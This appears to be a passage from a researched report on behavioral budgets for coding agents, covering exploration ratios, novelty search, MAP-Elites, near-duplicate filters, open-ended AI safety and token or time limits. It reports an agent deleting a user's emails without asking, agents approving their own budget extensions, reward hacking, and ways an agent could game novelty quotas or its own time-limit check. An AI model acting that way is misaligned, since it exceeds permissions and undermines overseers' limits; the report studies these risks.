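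*EvoAlloc* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of exploration while keeping the rest of the method the same. Because testing a program can take a lot of resources, a language model, called the allocator, selected which new programs to test fully. The exploration rate is the chance that the software tests a program that the allocator has rejected. On circle packing, rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 produced similar final scores, but the number of tokens needed to match an ordinary search varied substantially and was lowest at 0.3. With too little exploration, the allocator learned little about its mistakes, and with too much, the extra tests used up the savings.

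On this problem, the exact rate affected cost much more than quality. The rate applies only to rejected programs, so it is not directly comparable to the 20% in an 80/20 split. In the mathematics task below, a rate of 0.3 meant exploring 18.8% of all the programs the model proposed.

The next table compares this method, at a rate of 0.3, with ShinkaEvolve, the search system it builds on. ShinkaEvolve fully tests every program that passes some basic checks. Both had the same number of full tests. In the mathematics task, the search improved a program that guides a small language model through 30 competition problems. The figures are averages over five runs.

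| Task | Method | Final score | Tokens to match ShinkaEvolve's final score | Tokens for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | ShinkaEvolve | 2.343 | 6.1 million | 6.1 million |
| Circle packing | EvoAlloc | 2.547 | 0.7 million | 10.9 million |
| Mathematics | ShinkaEvolve | 35.3% | 89.8 million | 98.4 million |
| Mathematics | EvoAlloc | 39.6% | 35.3 million | 128.8 million |

The new method saves effort only if someone stops the search early. If it uses all its tests, it takes more effort, because it generates many more programs to choose from. The figures also exclude the earlier runs that supplied the allocator's first 50 examples.

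Exploration recovered some good programs that the allocator had rejected. On circle packing, 22 of the 296 rejected programs that the software tested set a new record for their run, as did 6 of 132 on the mathematics task. Most of these records came after the allocator had revised its strategy at least twice, so its judgment still needed checking even with experience. When Dai and colleagues hid the test results from the allocator but still let the search build on the recovered programs, the average circle-packing score fell from 2.547 to 2.446. This suggests that part of the benefit came from correcting the allocator's judgment. March's company, which gives up on new ideas after five failures, has no such correction.

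### Does the exact figure matter?

Mathematics gives a reason to explore at least a little. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExpEvolve*, consider two ideas that might explain why some programs score well. Suppose that every program the search has tested uses either both ideas or neither. The scores can't reveal which one matters, and more tests of the same kind won't help. If the best program is different in the two cases, and beats every other program by at least Δ, then in at least one of the cases the search must fall short of the best score by an average of at least

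Δ/2.

The search gets the same results in both cases, so it chooses each program with the same probability in both. The probabilities of choosing the two best programs can't add up to more than 1, so at least one of them is at most 1/2. To do better, the search has to test a program that uses one idea without the other. This supports some exploration, but it doesn't show that 20% is better than 5%.

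Chen and colleagues built a system that reserves a minimum share of its attempts for random exploration and uses the rest to try ideas that seem to have worked. They gave it 200 programs per run, with a minimum of 60% for batches of ten and 40% for batches of twenty. When progress stalls, the system switches most of the remaining attempts to random exploration for one batch, then a smaller share of them until the score improves. On average, random exploration rises from 60% of attempts to 96% and then drops to 72%, or from 40% to 94% and then to 58%.

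The version with the 40% minimum had the better average on six of the 11 mathematical problems, the version with the 60% minimum did better on two, and they tied on three. Because the batch sizes also differed, these results are weak evidence about the effect of the minimum shares. Both versions scored higher on most problems than a simpler system that always chose its example programs at random. On circle packing, they averaged about 2.635, compared with 2.617 and 2.623 for the simpler system. But the experiment doesn't show whether the method saves tokens, because the limit of 200 programs didn't count the extra model calls used to identify and label ideas.

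These results suggest that a designer doesn't need to find the perfect ratio, at least if the final score matters more than the cost. But the evidence is thin, because the only proper sweep of exploration rates covered a single geometry problem.

An adjustable exploration share should help most when the useful kind of work changes partway through. *AdaEvolve* gives the example of OpenEvolve on circle packing, where a person had to stop the search after 100 iterations and restart it with settings meant for refinement. The AdaEvolve system also had its largest advantages on tasks where improvements were rare and came in bursts, and smaller ones where progress was steady. But this comparison is between whole systems, so the adjustable share may explain only part of the advantage.

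### Without a score

All three search systems had an explicit score throughout, so none of these experiments compared an effort ratio with a detailed objective. They measured scores and costs, not safety. The score picked the winner and also determined when a search had stalled and should explore more. Tuesday's agent has no score. It could use a fixed 80/20 split, which is cruder than an adjustable ratio but doesn't need an objective. To adjust the ratio, the agent would have to rely on its own opinion of its progress, or the team would have to bring back Monday's tests.

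Exploration also doesn't fix a flawed score. Chen and colleagues prove a second result about programs that look equally good to the available evaluator but differ in real use. If the evaluator would report the same results in two possible situations, no amount of searching will reveal which program is best in practice. Their example is a circle-packing evaluator that tolerates tiny overlaps, and whose ranking may change under an exact check.

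The team could still enforce the ratio the way these systems do. Instead of asking the agent to keep to 80/20, the scaffold could prompt it to consolidate in four rounds out of five and to try something new in the fifth. This controls the ratio of prompts without anyone having to judge what counts as a new idea, but it doesn't guarantee the same ratio of work, because a model asked for something new may return a slight variation on what it did before. Some search systems also filter out near-duplicates for this reason. Because the schedule sets in advance which rounds are for exploring, the scaffold could run those on a copy of the codebase, where a bad idea can't damage the original.

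## Novelty quotas in open-ended search

A scaffold can prompt an agent for something new every fifth round, but to enforce a novelty quota it must also measure how much each attempt differs from earlier ones. The best-known way to measure this comes from evolutionary computation, in which researchers improve programs or robots by repeatedly copying them with small changes and choosing which copies to build on. The inventors of this method went further than a quota and rewarded only novelty.

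### Rewarding whatever is different

A score that measures progress can lead a search away from its goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such a score deceptive and compare it to a Chinese finger trap, where pulling your fingers apart feels like progress but escaping requires first pushing them together. Deception differs from reward hacking because a search that reached the top score would have achieved its goal. The search fails because it has to pass through low scores to reach the top one.

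Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the score. The designer describes each behavior by a few numbers, such as where a robot ends up. The program then calculates how far a new behavior x is from its k nearest neighbors, on average:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k)] / k.

The neighbors μ₁ to μ_k come from the current generation and from an archive of behaviors whose novelty exceeded a threshold when the search found them. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. The most novel individuals become the parents of the next generation. The archive discourages the search from returning to behaviors it has already found.

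Suppose k is 2, earlier robots ended at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the goal is at (2, 4), behind a wall. One new robot ends at (2, 2) and another at (7, 2). With squared distances, which the maze experiments used, the first robot's novelty is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the second's is (26 + 36)/2 = 31. A search that rewards closeness to the goal would build on the first robot, which is stuck behind the wall, while novelty search would build on the second.

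In the experiments, a small neural network steered a simulated robot that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. One version of the search rewarded robots for ending close to the goal, another rewarded them for ending far from where others had ended, and a third scored them at random. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots. The hard maze had dead ends near the goal that earned high scores for closeness, and the only way through led first into areas that scored much lower.

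| Maze | Solved with the objective | Solved with novelty | Solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, novelty search also needed about a third as many robots (18,274 on average, against 56,334). It was better at teaching a two-legged robot to walk, too, even though falling over in a new way could score as high as walking. Its robots traveled an average of 4.04 meters in 15 simulated seconds, compared with 2.88 meters for those trained on distance.

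So novelty beat an objective in a direct comparison, but the objective was crude. A score that measured distance along the corridors instead of in a straight line would not have led the search into dead ends. Lehman and Stanley measured success and speed, not safety, and their simulated robots could hit walls without damage. They also warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better". It doesn't refine a solution once it has found one, and someone still has to check each robot against the goal to know when to stop.

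Novelty search isn't a behavioral budget either. It maximizes novelty, which makes novelty its proxy objective, whereas a quota only sets a minimum.

Both depend on how the designer describes behavior. Ending positions suit a task about reaching a place. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, since robots on opposite sides of the goal could count as behaving the same. The amount of detail mattered much less. Recording 200 points along each robot's route made no significant difference, and a grid that distinguished only 16 ending positions still worked, though it took about three times as many attempts.

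### The maze with missing walls

With two outer walls missing, a robot could leave the maze and wander into empty space. Each slightly different direction led somewhere new, so the search could keep finding novelty without learning anything about corridors. The search's success rate fell from 39 in 40 to 5 in 100. Searching for the objective instead did no better in the open maze.

The walls of the closed maze limited where the robots could go, so once they had reached all the easy places, they could only end somewhere new by navigating better. A coding agent has no such built-in limit. It can always add another file, translate a program into another language or write one more calculator, and a novelty quota gives it a reason to do so. If the team wants useful novelty, it has to set limits itself.

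But a boundary also limits how much novelty is available. Suppose the scaffold describes each attempt by a number from 0 to 100, and an attempt counts as novel if it is at least 10 away from every earlier one. At most 11 attempts can be novel (at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100). If one in ten attempts must be novel, the agent can meet its quota for at most 110 attempts. After that, it must miss the quota or leave the boundary, unless the team lowers the threshold. A fixed novelty quota therefore suits a run of known length better than one with no end point.

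### Minimal criteria and grids

One way to build a boundary is to require every attempt to pass a basic test, called a minimal criterion. The search rejects any attempt that fails, however novel it is, and can judge the rest on their novelty. Lehman and Stanley suggest that natural evolution works roughly like this, because organisms can live in very different ways as long as they reproduce. For the open maze, the criterion could require the robot to end inside the original outline. For a coding agent, it could require that the program still runs and passes the existing tests.

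Suppose an agent makes 50 attempts overnight and one in ten must be novel. Eight attempts differ enough from their nearest neighbors to be novel, but four of those break existing tests. Only four count toward the quota of five, so the agent needs one more. As with Simon's satisficing, an attempt gains nothing by exceeding the novelty threshold. The agent therefore has less reason to push a flawed score to extremes, though it could still cheat to reach the threshold.

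Quality-diversity methods combine novelty with a score by keeping the best example of each kind. The standard one is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out in full. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features that should vary. For robots, the measure might be speed and the features height and weight. The program divides each feature into ranges, which creates a grid, and places some random designs in it. It then repeats three steps:

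1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of its design.
2. Measure the copy's performance and features, which determine its cell.
3. Keep the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the design already there.

The search can stop after a fixed time or once it has filled a certain percentage of the cells, and the second rule is already a quota.

For a coding agent, the grid might have five parts of the codebase along one side (tests, documentation, user interface, database and login system) and four sizes of change along the other, for 20 cells. Suppose the quota is 12 cells and the agent has filled 11. A change that scores 60 can't replace one that scores 70 in the same cell, but a change that scores 30 can fill an empty cell and complete the quota, because it has no occupant to beat. To keep out poor work, the team could add a minimal criterion, such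 as a score of at least 50.

With a minimal criterion, the team only has to define what passes, but MAP-Elites needs a score to choose the best design in each cell. If that score is Monday's test result, the agent has the same reasons to cheat as before, and the grid could fill with 20 different ways of fooling the tests.

Program-search systems still use these grids. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), for example, each agent works with a grid that has ten ranges for each feature. The choice of features matters because a grid only encourages variety in what it measures. *LEVI* (2026) compared grids with stronger and weaker features on a scheduling problem. With the weaker features, 77% of the programs kept belonged to two families, while the full method spread them across four and achieved a slightly higher best score, 50.4 instead of 49.3. The experiment used only three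 random seeds per condition and did not measure safety.

### Filtering out near-duplicates

Language models worsen the problem of trivial variation because they tend to make the same few kinds of change. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model rewrote a program 300 times in a row, for each combination of 50 prompts and three sizes of starting program. When small details such as individual values are ignored, 87% of the 150 chains contained fewer than 20 distinct program structures, and the median was about ten. For most prompts, an older method that replaces random parts of a program revisited the same programs far less often than the model did. The prompts included requests for "exploratory modifications", so asking for novelty isn't enough to get it.

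The ShinkaEvolve search system (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) therefore checks each proposal for novelty in two stages before testing it. First, an embedding model converts the editable part of the program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs get similar lists, and the system compares this list with those of earlier programs in the same group. If the closest match has a similarity above 0.95, where 1 means identical, a language model then judges whether the difference is meaningful.

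Lange and colleagues compared three versions on circle packing to find out which stage mattered. One accepted every proposal, one rejected those with similarity above 0.95, and one added the language-model judge. Rejecting near-duplicates helped substantially, and the judge added little. This is useful for designing a quota because a fixed threshold takes less compute than a judge and is harder to manipulate. But all three versions pursued the same score, so the experiment shows that a novelty requirement can make search toward an objective more efficient, and doesn't show that it can replace the objective.

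In effect, this filter is a novelty quota of 100% with a very low threshold, because every program must differ at least slightly from the others. It doesn't guarantee large differences. When Lange and colleagues used the system to improve existing programming contest entries, its proposals mostly stayed close to the programs it started from.

Two 2026 studies of systems that design neural networks show what happens when the minimal criterion changes or is removed. The system in *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026) trains a language model on its own successful designs. A design qualifies if it reaches 40% accuracy early in its training and differs enough from those already collected. Without the novelty filter, accuracy stayed acceptable but near-duplicates accumulated. With the filter but no accuracy threshold, poor designs regularly got in. The system therefore needed both a novelty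 requirement and a minimal criterion.

The other study, *Delta-Based Neural Architecture Search* (2026), used a filter that compares programs by overlapping ten-character fragments. For one model, loosening the filter's threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the number of accepted designs from 51 to 143 but roughly halved the distance between accepted designs, because many of the additional ones were near-duplicates. A team could nearly triple the number of novel designs it reports by changing this one setting.

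Counting accepted designs can mislead even if nobody changes the threshold. *QD-Rec* (2026) describes a search for varied recommendations in which a language model decides whether each candidate is new enough to keep. The collection kept growing, but its measured diversity barely changed after about 100 evaluations, probably because the model compared each candidate only with its closest neighbors and so the search kept filling gaps in areas it had already covered. The team should therefore check how widely the agent's work is spread, as well as how many items have passed.

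It is uncertain how much this machinery adds. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that two simple methods matched or beat popular program-search systems in every area tested, from mathematical bounds to machine-learning competitions. Even if a filter improves one of these systems, a much simpler method may still do as well.

### Noise and harm

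A good measure of novelty gives near-duplicates low scores, but it scores random noise too high. In research on curiosity, designers often reward an agent for encountering things it failed to predict. An agent that finds a television showing static may watch it forever, because it can never predict the next frame. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

Distance from an archive has the same weakness. Suppose 20 numbers between 0 and 1 describe each program's output. If the programs print random numbers, the squared distance between two outputs averages 20 × 1/6, or about 3.3. A thoughtful revision that changes five of the numbers by 0.1 each produces a squared distance of only 0.05. An agent could therefore fill a quota every time with a random number generator.

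One remedy is to require that an observer can learn from what the agent produces. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt a definition of this kind from earlier work. Let L(M_t, A) be the expected error when an observer who has seen the first t results predicts a later result A. The system is novel if, for any later result A_t′, there is an even later one, A_t*, that is harder to predict:

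L(M_t, A_t*) > L(M_t, A_t′).

It is learnable if seeing more of the history always helps, so that for t < t′ < t*,

L(M_t′, A_t*) < L(M_t, A_t*).

Static fails both tests once the observer knows that it is random, because later frames get no harder to predict and watching more of them doesn't improve the predictions. But the definition depends on the observer, so a scaffold would need a model of that observer to apply it. The definition also doesn't exclude harmful results, since a series of increasingly effective computer viruses could be both novel and learnable.

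The most serious problem with a quota is that, as the agent uses up harmless kinds of novelty, the remaining kinds are more likely to be dangerous. If the two largest sizes of change are dangerous in both the database and the login system, four of the grid's 20 cells are dangerous. The agent can then meet a quota of 16 without filling any of them, but not a quota of 17. Mouret and Clune point out that some cells may be impossible to fill. If two of the harmless cells are impossible to fill, even a quota of 15 forces the agent to make at least one dangerous change.

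In this example the team could remove the four cells from the grid, but in practice it often won't know which cells are dangerous until the agent has tried them. Past success is a poor guide because a novelty quota selects attempts for being unlike earlier ones. If an agent does similar work 1,000 times without an accident, the team has good reason to expect the next similar attempt to go well, but much less reason to expect the same of an unfamiliar one.

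### Creativity and control

The safety of open-ended search has been debated since at least 2020, when *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) described a basic tension between creativity and control. The paper distinguishes three things that can differ: what the designer wants, the incentives the designer builds into the search, and the incentives of the agents it produces. In ordinary training, the designer usually tries to express what they want directly through the built-in incentives, whereas in open-ended search those incentives are more often a guess about what will stimulate invention. A quota of one novel attempt in ten is a good example, since it specifies almost nothing about what the team hopes to get.

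Biological evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced human intelligence, which people then used to pursue things like art and justice, and to invent birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that much of what people value came from this departure from evolution's incentives, so they question the usual assumption in AI safety that a gap between the incentives of a search and those of its products is always bad. But the same example should worry a designer, who sets the incentives as evolution did and cannot be sure that the products will depart from them in a direction people like.

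The evidence on control is mixed. People have bred wolves into friendly dogs, and breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads that people released in Australia to control pests failed to do so and devastated wildlife. In the successful cases, people selected animals directly for the desired trait, which is closer to an objective than to a quota. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations and mostly propose research.

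Rohin Shah, who reviewed the paper in *Alignment Newsletter #115*, agreed that the problems were worth studying but expected the necessary work to be much the same as for powerful systems trained by reinforcement learning, differing only in difficulty. He was most interested in how the environment could help control the outcome, as the outer walls did in the maze.

Sheth and colleagues disagree with him about whether the problem is new. They argue that methods for matching an agent to a fixed objective can't be applied unchanged to a system that has none, and that the result of a safety check may not hold later because the system keeps changing. They cite an OpenClaw agent that began deleting a user's emails after the program shortened the agent's working memory, which removed an instruction to ask first. An advisory limit did fail in this case, but the agent was pursuing a task, not novelty,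 so the case is only indirect evidence about open-ended search.

Their central claim is that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. They present this as a structural fact but neither prove nor measure it. The claim is plausible for a system that already makes the best possible trade-off, but a badly designed system can improve on all three, for instance by rejecting near-duplicates before testing them and running the remaining programs in an isolated copy.

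They also answer three objections. The first is that groups of open-ended agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves, to which they reply that cooperation in a controlled experiment isn't evidence of reliable safety outside it. They accept the second, that open-ended search can improve safety by finding varied ways to attack and test other models, but say that the same abilities can produce failures that are harder to predict. The third is that constraints will either fail or stifle what makes these systems valuable. They answer that they want early safety analysis, not broad restrictions, and that creative freedom can be greater in art or games than in medicine.

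Supporters of open-endedness take these risks seriously. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues that any system worth building must at least solve them, and that safety and open-endedness should be developed together because the solutions may depend on the system's design. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether safety research must come before deployment or can proceed alongside it.

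Sheth and colleagues suggest novelty budgets that set a maximum, whereas a quota sets a minimum. Their budgets would limit how much each result may differ from the one before, and they also suggest keeping searches within a set distance of behavior known to be safe. A team could combine such a limit with a quota by requiring each novel attempt to be at least 2 units from every earlier one but no more than 5 from a known safe one. The fixed reference point is important because, if the limit of 5 applied only to the previous attempt, 20 steps in the same direction could take the agent 100 units away.

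The measure of distance must also reflect consequences. Changing one character in a harmless cleanup command can make it delete a whole disk, but a filter based on code similarity would treat the two versions as near-duplicates.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a test of both novelty and safety, in which a search in a maze must discover as many novel policies as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Researchers could run the test with a quota, with an objective and with both, and count the crashes as well as the discoveries. Avoiding every crash is hard because novelty search normally finds out where a policy leads by running it. To pass, the search would have to predict whether a policy will crash before running it, and it has the least data about novel policies.

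## Time limits and token ceilings

A limit on time, tokens or steps is the easiest behavioral budget to enforce because it needs only a counter. A novelty quota needs a measure of difference, and an 80/20 split needs a way to judge what counts as a new idea. But a limit of this kind also has the least to do with what the agent does. An hour of careful testing uses up as much of an eight-hour limit as an hour of reckless rewriting.

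### What a stopping point limits

Suppose each step an agent takes has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful step in n steps is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 9.5% for 100 steps and 63% for 1,000. Stopping after 100 steps therefore makes a run much safer. But to get the chance below 1%, the team would have to stop the agent after ten steps, when it would barely have started reading the codebase.

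The ceiling lowers the risk by lowering the amount of work. If a job takes 1,000 steps and the team splits it into ten runs of 100, each continuing from the files and notes the last one left, the total risk is still 63%. Ou's goalless agents worked this way, restarting repeatedly with whatever they had already built. Splitting the job helps only if something happens between runs, such as a person reviewing the changes or the scaffold discarding a damaged copy. Even then, an email the agent has already sent can't be undone.

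Saved state matters even more for harm that takes preparation. If working out how to fool a test suite takes 300 steps, an agent that starts from scratch every 100 steps will never work it out, but one that leaves itself notes can finish on the third run.

Nor does a ceiling limit how much damage one step can do. If harms simply add up, the expected loss is

number of steps × chance of harm per step × average damage.

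With average damage of $1 million, a run of 100 steps has an expected loss of $100,000. If the team withholds enough permissions to keep the average damage to $100, a run of 1,000 steps has an expected loss of $100.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant throughout the run. If an agent misreads its instructions, it may do the most damage in the first minute, before any reasonable limit applies. An agent that has run out of useful work may instead become more dangerous the longer it runs, so the ceiling would prevent the riskiest steps.

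A time limit is a particularly loose limit on the number of steps an agent can take. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timely Machine* that an agent's running time includes time spent waiting for its tools. When tools are slow, the number of rounds is roughly the time limit divided by the time each tool call takes. In eight hours, an agent could make 576 50-second calls or 14,400 two-second calls. If each call has a 0.1% risk of harm, the total risk is 44% in the first case and almost 100% in the second.

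The same time limit also allows some models to take more actions than others. Ma and colleagues had models of different sizes play text adventure games with artificial delays. With no delay and limits of 50 to 120 seconds, a model with 8 billion parameters outscored models with 14 and 32 billion on one game because it could make more moves. With a delay of about 50 seconds per move, the largest model did best on all four games. A team that cares about exposure should therefore count actions as well as hours.

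### Five-minute experiments

A time box can work well for a small, repeatable task. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a system in which an agent tries to improve the code that trains a small language model. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Together, these changes made a larger model train 11% faster. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried the system on his company's data and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments overnight.

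The agent may edit only one file, which contains the model and its training loop. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes and then scores how well it predicts text outside its training data. At that rate, 700 experiments would take 58 hours, so either "two days" is rounded or some experiments ended early.

The fixed time makes the results comparable. A bigger network may learn more from each example but get through fewer examples in five minutes, so a change has to justify the extra time it takes. Without the limit, the agent could improve its score just by training for longer. The limit makes the objective harder to game but doesn't replace it. Results are comparable only on the same machine, because a faster chip does more training in five minutes.

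The time limit is much less effective as a safety measure. It limits each experiment but not the agent, which kept going for two days and built on its earlier changes. If each experiment had a 0.1% chance of causing harm, 700 of them would have about a 50% chance of causing harm at least once. The rule that the agent may edit only one file probably limits damage more than the time limit does, though Karpathy also says that the agent has internet access. The time limit also isn't completely secure, because the five-minute figure is in a file that the agent may not change, but the code that checks it is in the file that the agent edits. Kahn's account covers speed and quality but includes no measurement of side effects.

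### Showing an agent its budget

A scaffold can always end a run, but it may do so at a bad moment, so developers often want the agent to pace itself as well. An agent can do that only if it takes the limit into account, which the agents in Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* apparently did not do. Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

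In its main experiments, Ramp gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a command line and real software bugs to fix, with a budget of 50,000 tokens per bug. A counter in the prompt showed the tokens used and remaining, with a warning that going over would end the run and fail the task. No agent mentioned the budget in more than 14,000 messages from several families of models. Average token use and success rates didn't noticeably change either, so there was little sign that agents took the budget into account without mentioning it. Grading the agent on how few tokens it used made no difference. When Ramp added a tool for requesting more budget, the agent never used it in more than 5,000 turns.

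When the agent reached the limit, Ramp then made it decide whether to continue. It approved its own extension 97% of the time when approval was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented both choices neutrally. The wording mattered a good deal, but continuing was arguably sensible, since the agent had been told to finish the task and faced no penalty for using more tokens.

To remove this conflict, Ramp gave the decision to a separate model, the controller. It received the task, the tokens used, the files changed, and the tests and commands run, but not the agent's opinion of its own progress. Approving an extension scored 1 if the agent went on to succeed and 0 if it failed, while denying it always scored ½. A controller should therefore approve whenever it estimates the chance of success to be above ½. Half the tasks in the test set would succeed and half would fail, so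 a controller that guessed would be right about half the time.

The table shows how often each controller made the right decision, first with only the evidence from the run, and then with a brief recommendation from "a colleague" that was either right or wrong.

| Controller | No advice | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 84% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 100% | 20% |
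| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 64% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 90% | 34% |

On 100 tasks, a controller that guessed could easily score from 40% to 60%, so without advice, only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 clearly did better than guessing. When Ramp told the controllers the true chance of success for each task, all six made the right decision every time, so they could apply the rule but couldn't estimate the chance from the evidence.

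Ramp's own accuracy figures imply that four of the six controllers approved between 53% and 59% of requests, about as many as the other two did, but were bad at choosing which ones to approve. Ramp blames optimism and writes that these four approved almost every request, which doesn't fit those figures.

The company concludes that control over spending belongs outside the agent. Its results support a hard limit more strongly than a second model as judge, since most of the judges did little better than chance and a single sentence could sway them. The experiments measured spending and task success but not harm, and every agent had a task.

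Showing an agent its budget can change what it does, but doesn't always restrain it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, agents answered questions by searching the web, with a hard limit of 100 searches and 100 page visits. A tracker gave them initial advice on how to use the tools at different budget levels, then showed them after each call how much they had left. With the tracker, accuracy on one set of difficult questions rose from 12.6% to 14.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 12.2% to 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. The gains were small, but accuracy rose in all nine combinations of models and question sets.

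These agents had been far below their limit. Without the tracker, Gemini made about 14 searches per question and then stopped because it had either settled on an answer or got stuck. The tracker probably helped by showing that plenty of budget was left. Even with a limit of 10, the agent with the tracker made slightly more searches than the one without it (8.5 against 7.9) and cost more (6.8 cents a question against 5.2). The 31.3% saving mentioned earlier was relative to an agent with a limit of 100.

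### Knowing when to give up

An agent can pace itself only if it has some idea of how much work is left. To test whether agents can estimate this, Lin and colleagues recorded them working without a budget. They then showed the same model each run turn by turn, asking it at every turn to estimate a range for the resources still needed or to declare the task impossible. They could score every answer because they knew how each run had ended. They tested five models in four environments: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that took several searches, software bugs, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage space.

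In all 20 combinations, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On the software bugs, the predicted range contained the true cost 6.5% to 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed the most bugs, at 71.9%, but GPT-5.2 Instant, which fixed only 57.8%, gave correct ranges more often.

The models were also slow to detect failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still classified the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

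Their answers were still useful. If the scaffold had ended each run the first time the model declared the task impossible, it would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This could matter for safety because a failing run adds risk without completing the task. If each step carried a 0.1% risk of harm, shortening a failing run from 1,000 steps to 720 would reduce the chance of harm from 63% to 51%, and shortening it to 360 would reduce it to 30%. Lin and colleagues didn't measure harm, though, and asking for an estimate at every turn of a live run would use some of the saved tokens.

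Training improved some of these skills more than others. Training on examples from the puzzle raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at predicting feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. But even after further training with reinforcement learning, the ranges it predicted for resource use contained the true figure only 47% of the time. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed completely, because the model either declared everything impossible or resorted to reward hacking by giving answers in an invalid format.

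### Six problems and one budget

Tuesday's agent also has to divide its eight hours among several jobs. *R^3-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar skill by giving models six problems to solve on one shared budget. Each set had three easy problems, two medium and one hard, drawn from mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. The budget was 20% or 80% of what the model normally used on such a set. The researchers measured it in tokens when the model had no tools and in actions when it did, and their software enforced the limit.

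They also ran every problem separately at several budget levels, five times at each level. From these results they calculated how the model could have divided its budget to solve the most problems. The calculated division did better than the model's own in 71 of 72 cases and tied in the other. The cases covered six models, three subjects, two budgets, and work with and without tools. With 20% of its usual tokens, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved an average of 1.38 programming problems out of six, while the calculated division would have solved 3.12. The calculated division somewhat overstates what a model could achieve, because it relies on hindsight and because a model may have been lucky in its five attempts at a particular level.

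The researchers also tried dividing the tokens equally among the problems. They scored this generously, counting a problem as solved if any of the separate attempts had succeeded within a sixth of the budget. With 80% of the usual tokens, equal division beat the models' own choices for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, though the paper's summary counts only three models. The same crude rule had performed about as well as portfolio optimizers, but here it failed badly when tokens were scarce. With 20% of its usual tokens, GPT-5.5 had only six tokens for each abstract problem.

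The models tended to use their tokens on problems in the order they appeared, even though that order was random. With the tight budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the output, depending on the model, compared with an equal share of 16.7%. Accuracy was always lower on the sixth problem than on the first. When the models had tools and a tight budget, most of them missed solvable problems mainly because they had used the budget on others. With the looser budget, they more often stopped partway through a problem that they had solved when working on it alone.

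In the setting with tools and the tight budget, Wang and colleagues then required three of the models to try every problem once before taking a second action on any of them. On programming, this raised the average number solved from 2.60 to 4.10 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2.02 to 2.92 for GLM-5.2 and from 1.00 to 1.56 for Hy-3. On abstract reasoning, it lowered Hy-3's average from 1.22 to 0.48. The researchers suggest that the rule helps when a quick attempt shows which problems deserve more effort, as a failed test does in programming.

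The rule "try everything once first" is a behavioral budget, and here it sometimes worked better than letting the agent decide how to divide its effort. But the rule still served the objective of getting the right answers, and Wang and colleagues did not measure safety.

### Teaching agents to keep to a limit

Ramp suggests that models ignore budgets because nothing in their training rewards using fewer resources. If so, different training should help. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, published in October 2026, compares eleven training objectives. Researchers at Apple and Oxford trained two Qwen models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mainly in a simulated set of apps where an agent carries out requests by writing code. They varied the budget from run to run and trained separate agents for limits on steps, tokens and calls to the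 apps. At every turn, the agent saw its total budget and how much was left.

One of the eleven objectives rewarded success alone, and the others each took account of the budget differently. The table shows four of these, with the reward for runs that stay within the budget and for runs that use 150% of it. The last column shows how far, on average, each method falls below the best method at each budget in the percentage of tasks completed within the budget.

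| Treatment of overspending | Success within budget | Failure within budget | Success at 150% | Failure at 150% | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 points |
| Fixed reward of −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 points |
| Penalty grows in a straight line | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.01 points |
| Penalty grows along a curve | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.82 points |

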